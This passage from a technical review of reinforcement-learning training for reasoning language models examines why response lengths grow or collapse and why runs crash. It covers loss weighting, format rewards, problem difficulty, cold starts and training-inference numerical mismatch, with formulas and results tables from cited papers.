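The training problems also affect response length, so the same loss can accompany either shrinking or growing responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports two runs of GSPO, which also gives every response equal weight, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a text-and-image model. Training on one set of problems led to length collapse. Responses grew after the team added the roughly 17,000 mathematics problems from DAPO, which require more complex reasoning.

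Responses can also grow without the bias that Liu and colleagues found. *SimpleRL-Zoo* used a token-level loss, and length still increased for nine of its ten models. A loss with no length bias still lengthens responses if longer ones are more often correct.

Which loss works better seems to depend on the starting model. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common reinforcement-learning techniques, tested both losses on two versions of Qwen3-8B. The base version learned faster and reached higher accuracy with the token-level loss, while the version that had been trained further after pretraining did better with per-response division in most settings. These results fit Ring-Zero's switch from one loss to the other.

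Huang and colleagues propose a compromise called Balanced Aggregation. It averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong responses, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each set. Long responses keep their influence within each set, but a difference in length between the sets no longer changes the balance between them. Across four combinations of model and training data, it had the highest final accuracy in three and the highest peak accuracy in two. Most of its leads were small. For Qwen3-1.7B trained on DAPO's problems, final accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 44.8% for per-response division and 43.6% for the token-level loss.

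### Problems the model never solves

Training on problems a model never solves can make its responses longer, even when the extra text never earns a reward. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* by using PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it always failed. Its responses grew longer even though every one received a reward of −0.5.

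Their explanation starts from how PPO assigns credit. The final reward affects the last token most, and its influence shrinks by a factor λ for each token further back. With the common setting λ = 0.95, these influences add up to about 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. The loss then averages over all T tokens in the response, so apart from errors in PPO's value network, the average advantage is

$$\bar A\approx\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

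where R is the final reward minus the value network's last prediction. If R is −0.5, the average is −0.1 for 100 tokens and −0.01 for 1,000. A long failure therefore adds less to the loss than a short one. For correct answers, R is positive and the formula favours short responses.

Fatemi and colleagues also point out that the loss fell as length rose. That correlation is weak evidence that the loss caused the growth, because the formula gives a smaller loss for longer failed responses. The growth itself is stronger evidence, since the reward was constant and did not favour longer answers.

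Fatemi and colleagues dispute Liu and colleagues' account of GRPO. They argue that every token in a response shares the same advantage, so dividing the sum over tokens by the response's length gives the same average at any length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 has an average of −1 at either 100 or 1,000 tokens. This is true of the loss's value, but the update depends on the loss's gradient, where each token still gets ten times as much weight in the shorter answer. Fatemi and colleagues also find that GRPO usually reinforces the shorter of two correct answers more strongly. Their PPO result relies on dividing by length too, because without it the total would be about R/(1 − λ) for a response of any length.

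GRPO behaves differently when every rollout fails, because all the advantages are then zero. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same distilled model with GRPO on four unsolvable problems, and its outputs quickly converged to fewer than 80 tokens. Only the KL penalty was still active, and they suggest that it was smaller for short responses. This doesn't explain how the collapse began, since the penalty is zero until the policy moves away from the reference model. The instruction-tuned 0.5-billion-parameter model whose responses fell to about 10 tokens had another incentive, a reward for writing digits.

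Training on problems that a model solves occasionally was more useful. Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of four AIME problems, with average success rates of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.16 before training. Accuracy rose and responses became shorter for each set, under both PPO and GRPO.

They then trained two distilled reasoning models with PPO on eight MATH problems. Average response length over four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 57.0% to 58.4% for the smaller model and from 71.6% to 72.1% for the larger, but only because of large gains on a multiple-choice science test. Both models became less accurate on all three mathematics benchmarks, by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. Both already produced long reasoning, so the results show that training can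 shorten it, but not that a base model could learn to reason from so few problems.

### Longer answers to problems already solved

Responses can keep getting longer on easy problems too. During Ring-Zero's training, Tang and colleagues tracked simple questions that the model answered correctly on its first attempt. Responses to these questions grew steadily longer, which the team calls length inertia. But the set of solved questions may have changed during training. If harder questions joined it later, average length would rise even if responses to the original questions got no longer.

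Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, avoided this problem by tracking fixed sets of questions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO's mathematics problems and sampled 32 answers to each test question at every checkpoint. At five points in the first 100 steps, they selected the questions with at least 28 correct answers and followed each set through the rest of training. Accuracy on these questions stayed largely stable, but responses kept getting longer.

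The team measured the excess as the "length-scaling tax":

$$\mathrm{LST}=\frac{L-L^\star}{L^\star}$$

L is the current average length on a fixed set, and L* is the shortest average at any checkpoint that met the accuracy requirement. The table gives the range over the five sets.

| Token limit | Training problems | Steps | Excess length | Gain in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | All | 240 | 14–21% | 9.1 points |
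| 8,192 | All | 240 | 26–41% | 9.7 points |
| 4,096 | All | 400 | 40–45% | 11.8 points |
| 4,096 for 300 steps, then 8,192 | All | 400 | 34–42% | 12.6 points |
| 4,096 | Hard only | 400 | 50–58% | 11.8 points |

Training only on hard problems increased the excess length without improving overall accuracy. As training went on, responses to a fixed set of 26 questions also contained more words of hesitation and self-correction, and more repeated word pairs. The model was already solving these questions, so the extra checking had little to correct.

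Wan and colleagues trace the growth to the shared weights. When every rollout for an easy question is correct, its advantages are zero and nothing in the reward preserves the short answer. Hard questions continue to change the model. Their effect on a token a in an easy context s is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\approx\eta\,w_{\text{hard}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^{\top}g_{\text{hard}}$$

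where η is the step size, w_hard is the share of hard questions in the batch and g_hard is their average update direction. The result is generally not zero, so training that lengthens answers to hard questions can lengthen easy ones as well. This does not depend on how the loss weights tokens. Methods such as DAPO that discard groups with only correct answers leave the drift uncorrected.

One remedy keeps ordinary reinforcement learning for unsolved questions. On solved questions, the model learns to match a teacher whose weights are a moving average of its own recent weights. On single-turn reasoning tasks, this took responses from 19.0% longer than the reference length to 3.7% shorter, with average accuracy equal to or better than that of ordinary training.

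### Token limits and truncated responses

The token limit affects how much a model can write and which responses earn a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens during training. Length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when the limit doubled from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

The effect of a bias in the loss would build up gradually, so it can't explain a sudden jump in length. Once the limit was raised, any response that it would have cut off could run longer immediately, even before the model learned anything new. Accuracy rose at the same time, which suggests that some of these responses would have reached a correct answer if they hadn't been cut off.

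Tang and colleagues compared response limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens on their 104-billion-parameter model. With the higher limit, responses were nearly twice as long on average, but the reward was only marginally higher. The model used the extra tokens on problems of all kinds, not just difficult ones.

Timing may explain some of the difference between these results. In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, a run with a limit of 8,192 tokens from the start had more excess length at step 240 and began to collapse around step 250. Raising the limit after 300 steps led to less excess length and higher accuracy than keeping it at 4,096. DeepSeek also raised its limit late, when its model already reasoned well.

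Truncation can also penalise good reasoning. If a response reaches the length limit before giving an answer, the reward program normally marks it wrong. Every token then gets a negative advantage if other rollouts in the group succeed, even if each step was sound. *DAPO* describes this as reward noise, because the model could learn to avoid a valid method that took too long.

DAPO's first answer was to leave truncated responses out of the loss, which gave it an early gain of six points on AIME 2024. This stops the false punishment, but it also means that endless repetition costs nothing once it reaches the limit. The team then added a gradual penalty for length:

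$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0,&|y|\le 16{,}384\\[4pt]\dfrac{16{,}384-|y|}{4{,}096},&16{,}384<|y|\le 20{,}480\\[4pt]-1,&|y|>20{,}480\end{cases}$$

A gradual length penalty lowers the reward for long responses, which is otherwise +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5 and so earns 0.5, still well above any wrong answer. The penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%.

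Parts of the reward other than a length penalty can also affect length. A KL penalty inside the reward can discourage long responses, and a loose format rule allowed the model to add garbled text after the answer in one of Ring-Zero's test runs.

### When longer responses reflect better reasoning

Length alone doesn't show whether the extra text is useful checking or repetition. *SimpleRL-Zoo* therefore used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to look for four behaviours in responses to olympiad problems: backtracking from an error, verifying results, setting subgoals and enumerating cases. The table shows the changes alongside average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

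| Base model | Change in behaviour during training | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Subgoals became 4–5 times as common; verification and enumeration also rose | 12.1% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same pattern | 18.5% → 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verification and enumeration became 3–4 times as common | 10.6% → 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Same pattern as Llama | 11.3% → 29.2% |
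| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% of responses | 27.6% → 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Little change from a high starting level | 40.3% → 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Little change from a high starting level | 45.9% → 61.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Stayed low | 5.3% → 18.6% |

For Llama, DeepSeek-Math and Mistral-Small-24B, the behaviours increased along with the length of responses that stopped normally. DeepSeek-Math's responses grew from about 300 to more than 1,200 tokens in 80 training iterations, while its accuracy more than doubled. These three models are the clearest cases of longer responses reflecting a change in reasoning. The two larger Qwen models gained just as much accuracy with only small increases in length and little change in behaviour.

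Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 37.2% to 59.5% while the length of its completed responses barely changed, so better results do not require longer answers. By contrast, when Mistral-Small-24B was trained with only one or four rollouts per question, its responses grew rapidly longer without a matching gain in accuracy. Groups of 32 rollouts gave steadier lengths and, after 100 steps, about six points more accuracy than groups of eight.

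Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base produced phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. Self-reflection appeared more often in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, but the responses that contained it were not necessarily more accurate.

Trained models often write longer responses when they are wrong. Fatemi and colleagues found that on a 500-problem sample of MATH, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 3,518 tokens in correct answers and 11,519 in wrong ones. Difficulty explains at least some of this gap, because hard problems tend to produce both longer attempts and more mistakes. The comparison therefore does not show that cutting an answer short would make it more accurate.

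## How do reward rules, problem difficulty and the starting model cause collapse?

A reward program has to find the final answer in a response before checking it. Most runs therefore have the model put its answer in a fixed place, such as a LaTeX box or a pair of tags, and many also reward or penalise the format itself. Following a format is usually much easier for a base model than solving the problem, and in policy-gradient training the model learns to earn easy rewards first.

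### Why the easiest reward comes first

Suppose that a behaviour with probability p earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The average reward is p, so the behaviour has an advantage of 1 − p and the alternative has an advantage of −p. Under the basic policy gradient, the behaviour's logit rises by ηp(1 − p) and the alternative's falls by the same amount. The gap between the two logits therefore grows by

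$$2\eta\,p(1-p)$$

If a base model uses the required format 20% of the time and answers correctly 0.1% of the time, the gap grows by 0.32η for the format and by 0.002η for the correct answer, which is 160 times slower. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps the rarer behaviour, but with groups of 16 the difference is still about 100 times, because 98% of groups contain no correct answer. (This treats the two rewards separately and assumes independent logits.)

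Learning the format first does no harm if correct answers follow. Training goes wrong when a format rule penalises correct answers, or when a model can earn the easy reward without solving anything, as the small model did when it wrote bare digits to earn an integer reward.

### Strict and loose format rules

*SimpleRL-Zoo* compared its usual reward, which depends only on correctness, with a stricter one that gave −1 to any response without its final answer in a LaTeX box. Under the stricter reward, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and the model eventually collapsed.

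Such a rule can work against correct answers. Suppose, for example, that a group of eight has three correct and four wrong answers without a box, and one wrong answer in a box. Suppose also that a wrong answer in a box gets 0, and that the correctness-only program can find an answer outside a box.

| Response | Number | Advantage, correctness only | Advantage, strict format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no box | 3 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
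| Wrong, in a box | 1 | −0.77 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, no box | 4 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

The strict rule strongly reinforces the one boxed answer, which is wrong, and makes the three correct ones less likely. This fits the paper's explanation that a format penalty discourages useful exploration in models that don't yet follow instructions well. That explanation doesn't cover why Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the format from the start, later lost accuracy and wrote much shorter reasoning.

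The prompt can cause similar trouble. In preliminary runs, weaker models produced a lot of irrelevant or nonsensical text early in training when the prompt asked for a boxed answer. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and the two smallest Qwen models instead received a simpler prompt that asked only for step-by-step reasoning.

Ring-Zero had the opposite problem, a rule that was too loose. Tang and colleagues compared two formats on their 104-billion-parameter model. Format A required only tags around the reasoning. Format B also required tags around the answer, and the response had to end immediately after the closing tag. With Format A, the model added endless garbled text after its answer, so responses rapidly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. Format B stopped this, and the team used it throughout training.

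Format A did not penalise text after the answer, so the reward for a correct answer also reinforced any garbled text that followed it. Format B required the model to stop after answering.

Format B and the box rule are both strict, but Format B prevented a collapse, while the box rule seems to have caused one. The models differ greatly in size, and the box rule used a penalty where Ring-Zero offered an extra point. The behaviour each rule requires may also matter, since stopping after the answer is useful in itself, whereas a box around the answer only helps the reward program. No experiment has separated these explanations.

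### Rewards for patterns in the reasoning

Some teams also apply reward rules to the reasoning itself. *CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on multiple-choice questions in law and medicine. The models were already instruction-tuned, so this was RLVR but not zero RL. In a pilot run with ordinary rewards on law questions, accuracy rose, but so did the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer, from 7% to 31%.

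Their remedy is a consistency reward. A 7-billion-parameter language model reads the reasoning, lists the options the reasoning supports, and triggers a penalty if these differ from the final answer. The full method had almost the same average accuracy as standard reinforcement learning (61.3% compared with 61.1%), but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent rose from 51.4% to 58.9%.

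When regular expressions, which search text for fixed patterns, replaced the language model, answer accuracy fell by 11.4%, and responses became shorter and concentrated on matching the patterns. The trained model did little better on new kinds of question.

Using a language model as the checker does not remove the risk of collapse. Lin and colleagues' method begins with a short stage on 500 questions that rewards the model for analysing each option in turn. Without this stage, responses became much shorter and more superficial, because the checker finds less to contradict in vague reasoning. Responses also became simpler and poorer with a 1.5-billion-parameter checker, which caught only 40% of inconsistencies.

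A strict rule can work well if it checks the substance of the reasoning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems, where a program could verify every step, a check that few real tasks allow. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised pass@1 by 4–5% on problems harder than those in training. Their strictest rule, which rewarded an answer only if all the reasoning was right, also brought substantial gains.

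### Matching problems to the model

Even a perfect reward rule gives no signal when every rollout in a group gets the same score. If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance of such a uniform group is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

If the model solves a question 20% of the time, the chance that 16 rollouts are all correct or all wrong is about 3%. That chance rises to 85% if the model solves the question 1% or 99% of the time.

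*SimpleRL-Zoo* therefore sorted its training problems into three sets of about 8,000 and chose one for each model:

| Set | Problems | Models in the main runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | GSM8K and level 1 of MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1, DeepSeek-Math-7B |
| Medium | MATH levels 1–4 | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
| Hard | MATH levels 3–5 | Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 32B |

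The team trained two of the models on all three sets. Mistral-7B-v0.1 did worse when trained on harder problems. On the hard set, its responses grew much longer with no gain in accuracy, which the team calls training collapse. Qwen2.5-7B instead had lower accuracy and shorter responses when trained on easier problems, and on the easy set its responses became shorter during training.

The models' scores before training may explain why. Mistral solved 21.2% of GSM8K and 4.2% of the MATH sample. If it were equally likely to solve every problem within each dataset, about 15% of its groups of eight answers would be uniform on GSM8K and 71% on MATH. Qwen solved 88.2% and 64.6%, so its figures would be 37% and 3%. Uniform groups are more common than these estimates because real problems vary in difficulty.

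A group whose rollouts all get the same reward leaves the policy almost unchanged, so these groups alone can't explain why Mistral's responses grew. The few groups with mixed rewards may have caused the growth. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, one success among eight rollouts gets an advantage of +2.65, even if it was a lucky guess. *SimpleRL-Zoo* did not test whether removing this division, as Dr. GRPO does, would have prevented the collapse.

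As a model improves, more questions become too easy to give a useful signal. *DAPO* reports that the share of questions with only correct rollouts kept rising during training. The gradient for each batch then comes from fewer questions and becomes noisier. If all rollouts get the same reward on 60% of a batch of 512 questions, only about 205 questions contribute to the gradient.

DAPO avoids this by filtering out uniform groups and sampling more questions until the batch is full. Filtering brought the largest of DAPO's gains and let the model reach the same accuracy sooner, despite the extra sampling. The longest responses usually determine how long a round of sampling takes, so additional questions need not slow it down much.

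A team can also make the problems harder as the model improves. Ring-Zero's first phase used simpler problems for 2,800 steps and then switched to harder ones, and reward and response length kept increasing after the switch. Tang and colleagues warn that too many easy problems waste computation and stall learning.

Easy problems can still suit a capable model, though. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on four sets of questions with several prompts. With the prompt Qwen's developers use for mathematics, training on GSM8K's grade-school problems gave the best final result and nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. With DeepSeek-R1-Zero's prompt, which suited the model poorly, narrow sets of questions led to lower final accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that with the Qwen prompt, the model already had the mathematical knowledge and training only reinforced its use.

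In the arithmetic experiments by Zhang and colleagues, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning extended the models' abilities most reliably when it used problems just beyond that range, with 11 to 14 operations. The gains carried over to problems with 15 to 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a model usually fails on a single attempt but solves at least once in many attempts.

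### When no rollout ever succeeds

Filtering does not help if every group fails, because nothing remains to train on. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this case in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a path-finding task. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, with branches leading out from a central point, and must write the path from the centre to a given end point. The hard version has 10 branches of 10 points each.

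The starting model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so this was not zero RL either. It never found a correct path in the hard version. Prakash and Buvanesh tried four methods, three of them designed for tasks where rewards are rare:

- Dr. GRPO served as the ordinary baseline, with five rollouts for each question.
- VinePPO scores each step of a response. It samples several continuations from before and after the step, and gives the step credit if it raises the success rate.
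- Progress Rewards does something similar, but a different model, called the prover, writes the continuations. It then adds the step scores to the final reward.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning aims for at least one correct answer among N attempts, which should encourage variety.

All four ended with a success rate of zero. They did solve a version with three branches of three points, where the starting model already succeeded about 20% of the time, so the implementations worked at least in that setting.

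VinePPO failed because its step scores are also zero unless some continuation reaches the right answer. Progress Rewards can avoid this with a better prover. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers. One solved about 65% of the hard problems and gave nonzero scores to about 50% of steps, while the other solved about 85% and gave nonzero scores to about 60%. The trained model still solved nothing, and its responses often degenerated into characters or words repeated until they filled the context window. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers differed too much from the model in training, since a step that helps a stronger model finish may not help a weaker one.

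Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed in a similar way on an easier version with five branches of five points, which Dr. GRPO could solve. With the KL coefficient at its usual value of 0.001, responses quickly grew longer and the model repeated the same character. When failure is almost certain, this method gives failed responses very large negative weights, so the updates sharply lower the probability of everything the model samples, with no correct response to reinforce. Lowering the KL coefficient gradually from 0.1 to 0.001 kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

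Adding easier problems worked where the new algorithms had not. With Dr. GRPO and an equal mixture of the hard graphs and the five-by-five ones, the model learned to solve the hard task. Other easy graphs did not help:

| Graphs mixed with the hard ones | What the model learned | Result on hard graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 points | To search several branches | Solved |
| 2 branches of 5 points | Often to try only two branches before answering | Failed |
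| 5 branches of 2 points | To look the answer up in the list of connections | Failed |
| All three kinds | To solve every kind in the mixture | Solved |

In the two failed mixtures, the training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model had learned all of the easy half and none of the hard half. Here too, the model first learned what earned reward most easily, which helped only if the same strategy also worked on harder problems. Since it is difficult to predict which strategies will do so, Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including problems of every available difficulty.

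The experiments used one small model and one artificial task, so the result may not hold for mathematics or programming. The remedy also needs some problems that the model can already solve, and which problems a base model can solve depends on its pretraining.

### What the starting model already knows

Qwen2.5 models, the usual choice for reproducing DeepSeek-R1-Zero, are unusual base models. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 MATH questions without instructions. The Qwen2.5 models always answered. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer rather than continue the text, and the Llama and DeepSeek models needed a suitable prompt. With their best prompts, all the models could find some correct answers in eight attempts, but Qwen2.5 models found the most.

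Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores depended heavily on the prompt. It averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks when given only the question, 26.5% with Qwen's own prompt and 0.0% with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining included questions joined directly to their answers, which would make the models resemble fine-tuned ones.

The choice of prompt can change how much zero RL appears to achieve. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 7.9% with DeepSeek's prompt and 33.1% with none, and training could bring it to about 40% either way. Training appears to add 32 points with the prompt and only 7 without it, because much of the larger gain restores ability that the prompt had disrupted.

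Pretraining also affects how much reinforcement learning can improve a weaker model. Reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B, but worked much better after Liu and colleagues gave the model extra pretraining on mathematical text. Adding concatenated question-answer text also helped. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which Llama models, after further training on structured reasoning, came close to the performance of stronger Qwen models under reinforcement learning.

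A small amount of relevant pretraining data can be enough for reinforcement learning to succeed. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning failed to carry arithmetic skills over to a new type of story when simple examples of that type made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The models were very small and the data was artificial, so the 1% threshold may not apply elsewhere.

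### Does fine-tuning first help or hurt?

A base model that can't follow instructions or find correct answers can be fine-tuned on examples before reinforcement learning, a step known as a cold start. *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that conventional examples can do lasting damage. It fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, for either 100 or 500 steps, then applied reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models started with higher accuracy than the base model, but their accuracy levelled off lower and their responses were shorter. They also developed less verification and backtracking.

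A second experiment used OpenHermes-2.5, a general set of instructions and responses. The table shows each model's results at its best point in 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. The average covers six mathematics benchmarks. AMC is an American school competition.

| Fine-tuning steps | Average | GSM8K | MATH sample | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6% | 92.0% | 70.6% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 48.2% | 93.0% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
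| 20 | 44.6% | 92.6% | 65.2% | 38.4% |
| 200 | 38.9% | 90.3% | 59.0% | 26.9% |
| 1,000 | 34.4% | 88.9% | 48.8% | 18.1% |
| 4,000 | 34.0% | 87.7% | 52.0% | 21.6% |

Twenty steps of fine-tuning, or about 10,000 examples, were enough to lower the average score by five points. Grade-school arithmetic scores hardly fell, but the competition score fell by half or more with heavy fine-tuning. A likely reason is that imitating short answers makes long reasoning rarer, so reinforcement learning has fewer chances to sample and reward it. The models might have recovered some of the loss if trained for more than 100 iterations.

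These examples did not come from models that reason at length, and the paper suggests that long reasoning might make a better cold start. DeepSeek used this kind of cold start for DeepSeek-R1, which scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME 2024, so fine-tuning at least did not prevent a high final score. The distilled models in *JustRL* also kept improving under reinforcement learning.

In Ring-Zero's self-distillation phase, Tang and colleagues instead fine-tuned the original base model on shortened correct responses from its trained version. On AIME 2026, the trillion-parameter model scored 84.2% before this step, 88.1% after it and 92.5% after more reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning had left room for improvement.

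The training examples probably explain much of the difference from *SimpleRL-Zoo*. Ring-Zero's model imitated reasoning that reinforcement learning had already discovered, including the checking and backtracking that short textbook solutions leave out. But no reported run continued the first phase for the same amount of computation, so it is uncertain whether self-distillation works better than more zero RL.

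Training a smaller model to imitate an expert model may be a better use of resources than running zero RL on it. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their 104-billion-parameter base model on responses from the expert model produced in the first phase. It reached 86.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 71.2% when they trained it with zero RL instead. This approach requires another model that has already learned the reasoning.

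## Why do some runs crash after training well?

A run can have a sound reward, suitable problems and a capable base model and still crash after hundreds or thousands of steps of progress. One common cause is a numerical discrepancy called the training-inference mismatch. Large runs normally use one program to sample rollouts and another to compute gradients, and the two give slightly different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights.

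Teams use separate programs for sampling and training because the two jobs differ. A sampling program generates many responses in parallel, one token at a time, while a training program processes whole responses at once and calculates gradients. Ring-Zero used SGLang for sampling and Megatron for training. vLLM is another common sampling program.

### How the same weights give different probabilities

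Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format common in language-model training. The next number after 2 in this format is 2.015625. If a program adds 0.0078125 to 2 twice, the result is still 2, because each addition lands exactly halfway between the two numbers and rounds back down. If it adds the two copies of 0.0078125 together first and then adds 2, the result is 2.015625.

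A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, and the sampling and training programs often group those numbers differently. One reason is that the sampling program usually splits each layer's calculations across several processors for speed, while the training program typically does not, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* explains.

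The softmax then turns small differences in logits into differences in probability. BF16 gets coarser as numbers grow, and between 16 and 32 its values are 0.125 apart. Suppose the programs round one token's logit to neighbouring values in that range and agree on all the others. If the sampler gives the token probability p and the training program's logit is higher by δ, the ratio of the two probabilities is

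$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{sample}}}=\frac{e^{\delta}}{1+p\,(e^{\delta}-1)}$$

With δ = 0.125, this gives:

| Probability in the sampling program | Probability in the training program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.911 | 1.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 1.062 |
| 0.1 | 0.112 | 1.118 |
| 0.01 | 0.0113 | 1.132 |

The same rounding error shifts the ratio by about 1% for a likely token and 13% for a rare one. An error twice as large would put the rare token's ratio at 1.28, above the usual limit of 1.2. If the token came from a correct rollout, clipping would then exclude it from the update before the model had learned anything.

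Errors also add up over a response. If each token's log-probability is off by a random amount of about 0.01, the total over 10,000 tokens is typically off by about 1, which changes the response's probability by a factor of 2.7. A consistent error of 0.001 per token would add up to 10, or a factor of about 22,000. GRPO computes a separate ratio for each token, so its ratios don't include this total. But the sampling program generated the text before each token, so the batch still differs from what the training program's policy would have produced.

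Training can therefore be off-policy even with one update per batch. If a team calculates both probabilities in the importance ratio with the same program, every ratio is 1 at the first update, which hides the mismatch.

### The course of a crash

Rounding errors are present from the first step, so something must make their effect grow. Tang and colleagues point to two causes in Ring-Zero. The training objective strengthens unlikely tokens, where the two programs' results differ most, and it lengthens responses, so errors build up over more tokens. Poor updates can then produce a model for which the results differ even more.

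In Ring-Zero's failed test runs, the gap between the programs' log-probabilities grew without limit, entropy collapsed and the reward crashed. Tang and colleagues say the reward fell last, but not whether the gap or the entropy moved first. Entropy could also rise sharply if the damaged model starts to write nonsense.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) identifies a surge in average response length as a reliable early warning of a crash. Its remedy is to lower the learning rate when the surge appears. This kept training stable at several model sizes, limited the mismatch and reached higher peak performance than either importance sampling or a constant learning rate. In zero RL, though, responses also lengthen when training is going well, so this remedy might slow a healthy run.

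*Beyond Precision* concludes that the mismatch between training and inference is an optimisation failure that develops during training, rather than a fixed numerical flaw. However, *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) built a training system with no mismatch for comparison and found that the mismatch alone can be a significant factor in triggering collapse. These findings are compatible, because rounding differences can start the failure and large or noisy updates can make it worse.

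### Correcting for the wrong sampler

Importance sampling corrects for the mismatch by reweighting tokens. If the sampling program gives token a probability μ_a, the training program gives it π_a, and g_a is the token's contribution to the gradient, then

$$\sum_a\mu_a\,\frac{\pi_a}{\mu_a}\,g_a=\sum_a\pi_a\,g_a$$

Multiplying each sampled token's contribution by π_a/μ_a, the training program's probability for that token divided by the sampling program's, gives the average that the training program's policy would have produced in that context. But rare tokens can get very large weights. If the sampling program gives a token probability 0.0001 and the training program gives it 0.002, the weight is 20, and one such token can dominate an update.

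Truncated importance sampling caps the weight at C, replacing π_a/μ_a with min(π_a/μ_a, C). With C = 2, the weight in the example falls from 20 to 2. The cap makes updates less noisy but biases their average. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes importance sampling as the standard remedy, citing Yao and colleagues (2025) among others, and proposes a calibrated version to manage this trade-off.

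IcePop, which came from the team behind Ring-Zero's base models, instead drops tokens on which the programs disagree by more than set thresholds. Tang and colleagues compared it with their own correction on the 104-billion-parameter model:

| Method | How it calculates the importance ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Both probabilities from the sampling program | Collapsed within about 800 steps |
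| IcePop | As in the baseline, with thresholds | Failed around step 2,700 |
| Ring-Zero's correction | Current probability from the training program, old one from the sampling program | Stable throughout |

Suppose the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the training program gives it 0.01. Before any update, the baseline's ratio is 1, so the token gets full weight even though the sampling program picks it twice as often as the training program would. Ring-Zero's ratio is 0.5, which corrects for this. Using this ratio also saves time, because the sampling program doesn't have to recalculate any probabilities.

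Tang and colleagues say their method avoids tuning a threshold, but their objective still caps the ratio at 5, so it is in effect a form of truncated importance sampling. Short tests can miss late failures like IcePop's, which would have looked like a success after 2,000 steps.

The gap was much smaller after Ring-Zero's self-distillation phase, which Tang and colleagues describe as wiping out accumulated numerical errors. A rounding error's effect on the weights persists after the calculation that produced it, even though the error itself does not. Self-distillation discarded those weights, and its shorter responses leave less room for errors to add up.

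*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ryabinin, 2026) attributes the instability mainly to drift, a small, consistent bias between the programs that accumulates with every step, whereas random errors would partly cancel out. Ryabinin adds a term to the update that cancels the drift. In tests on models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, this correction matched or beat importance sampling when the sampling program used quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision to save time and memory. Its advantage grew as the mismatch worsened.

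### More precise numbers

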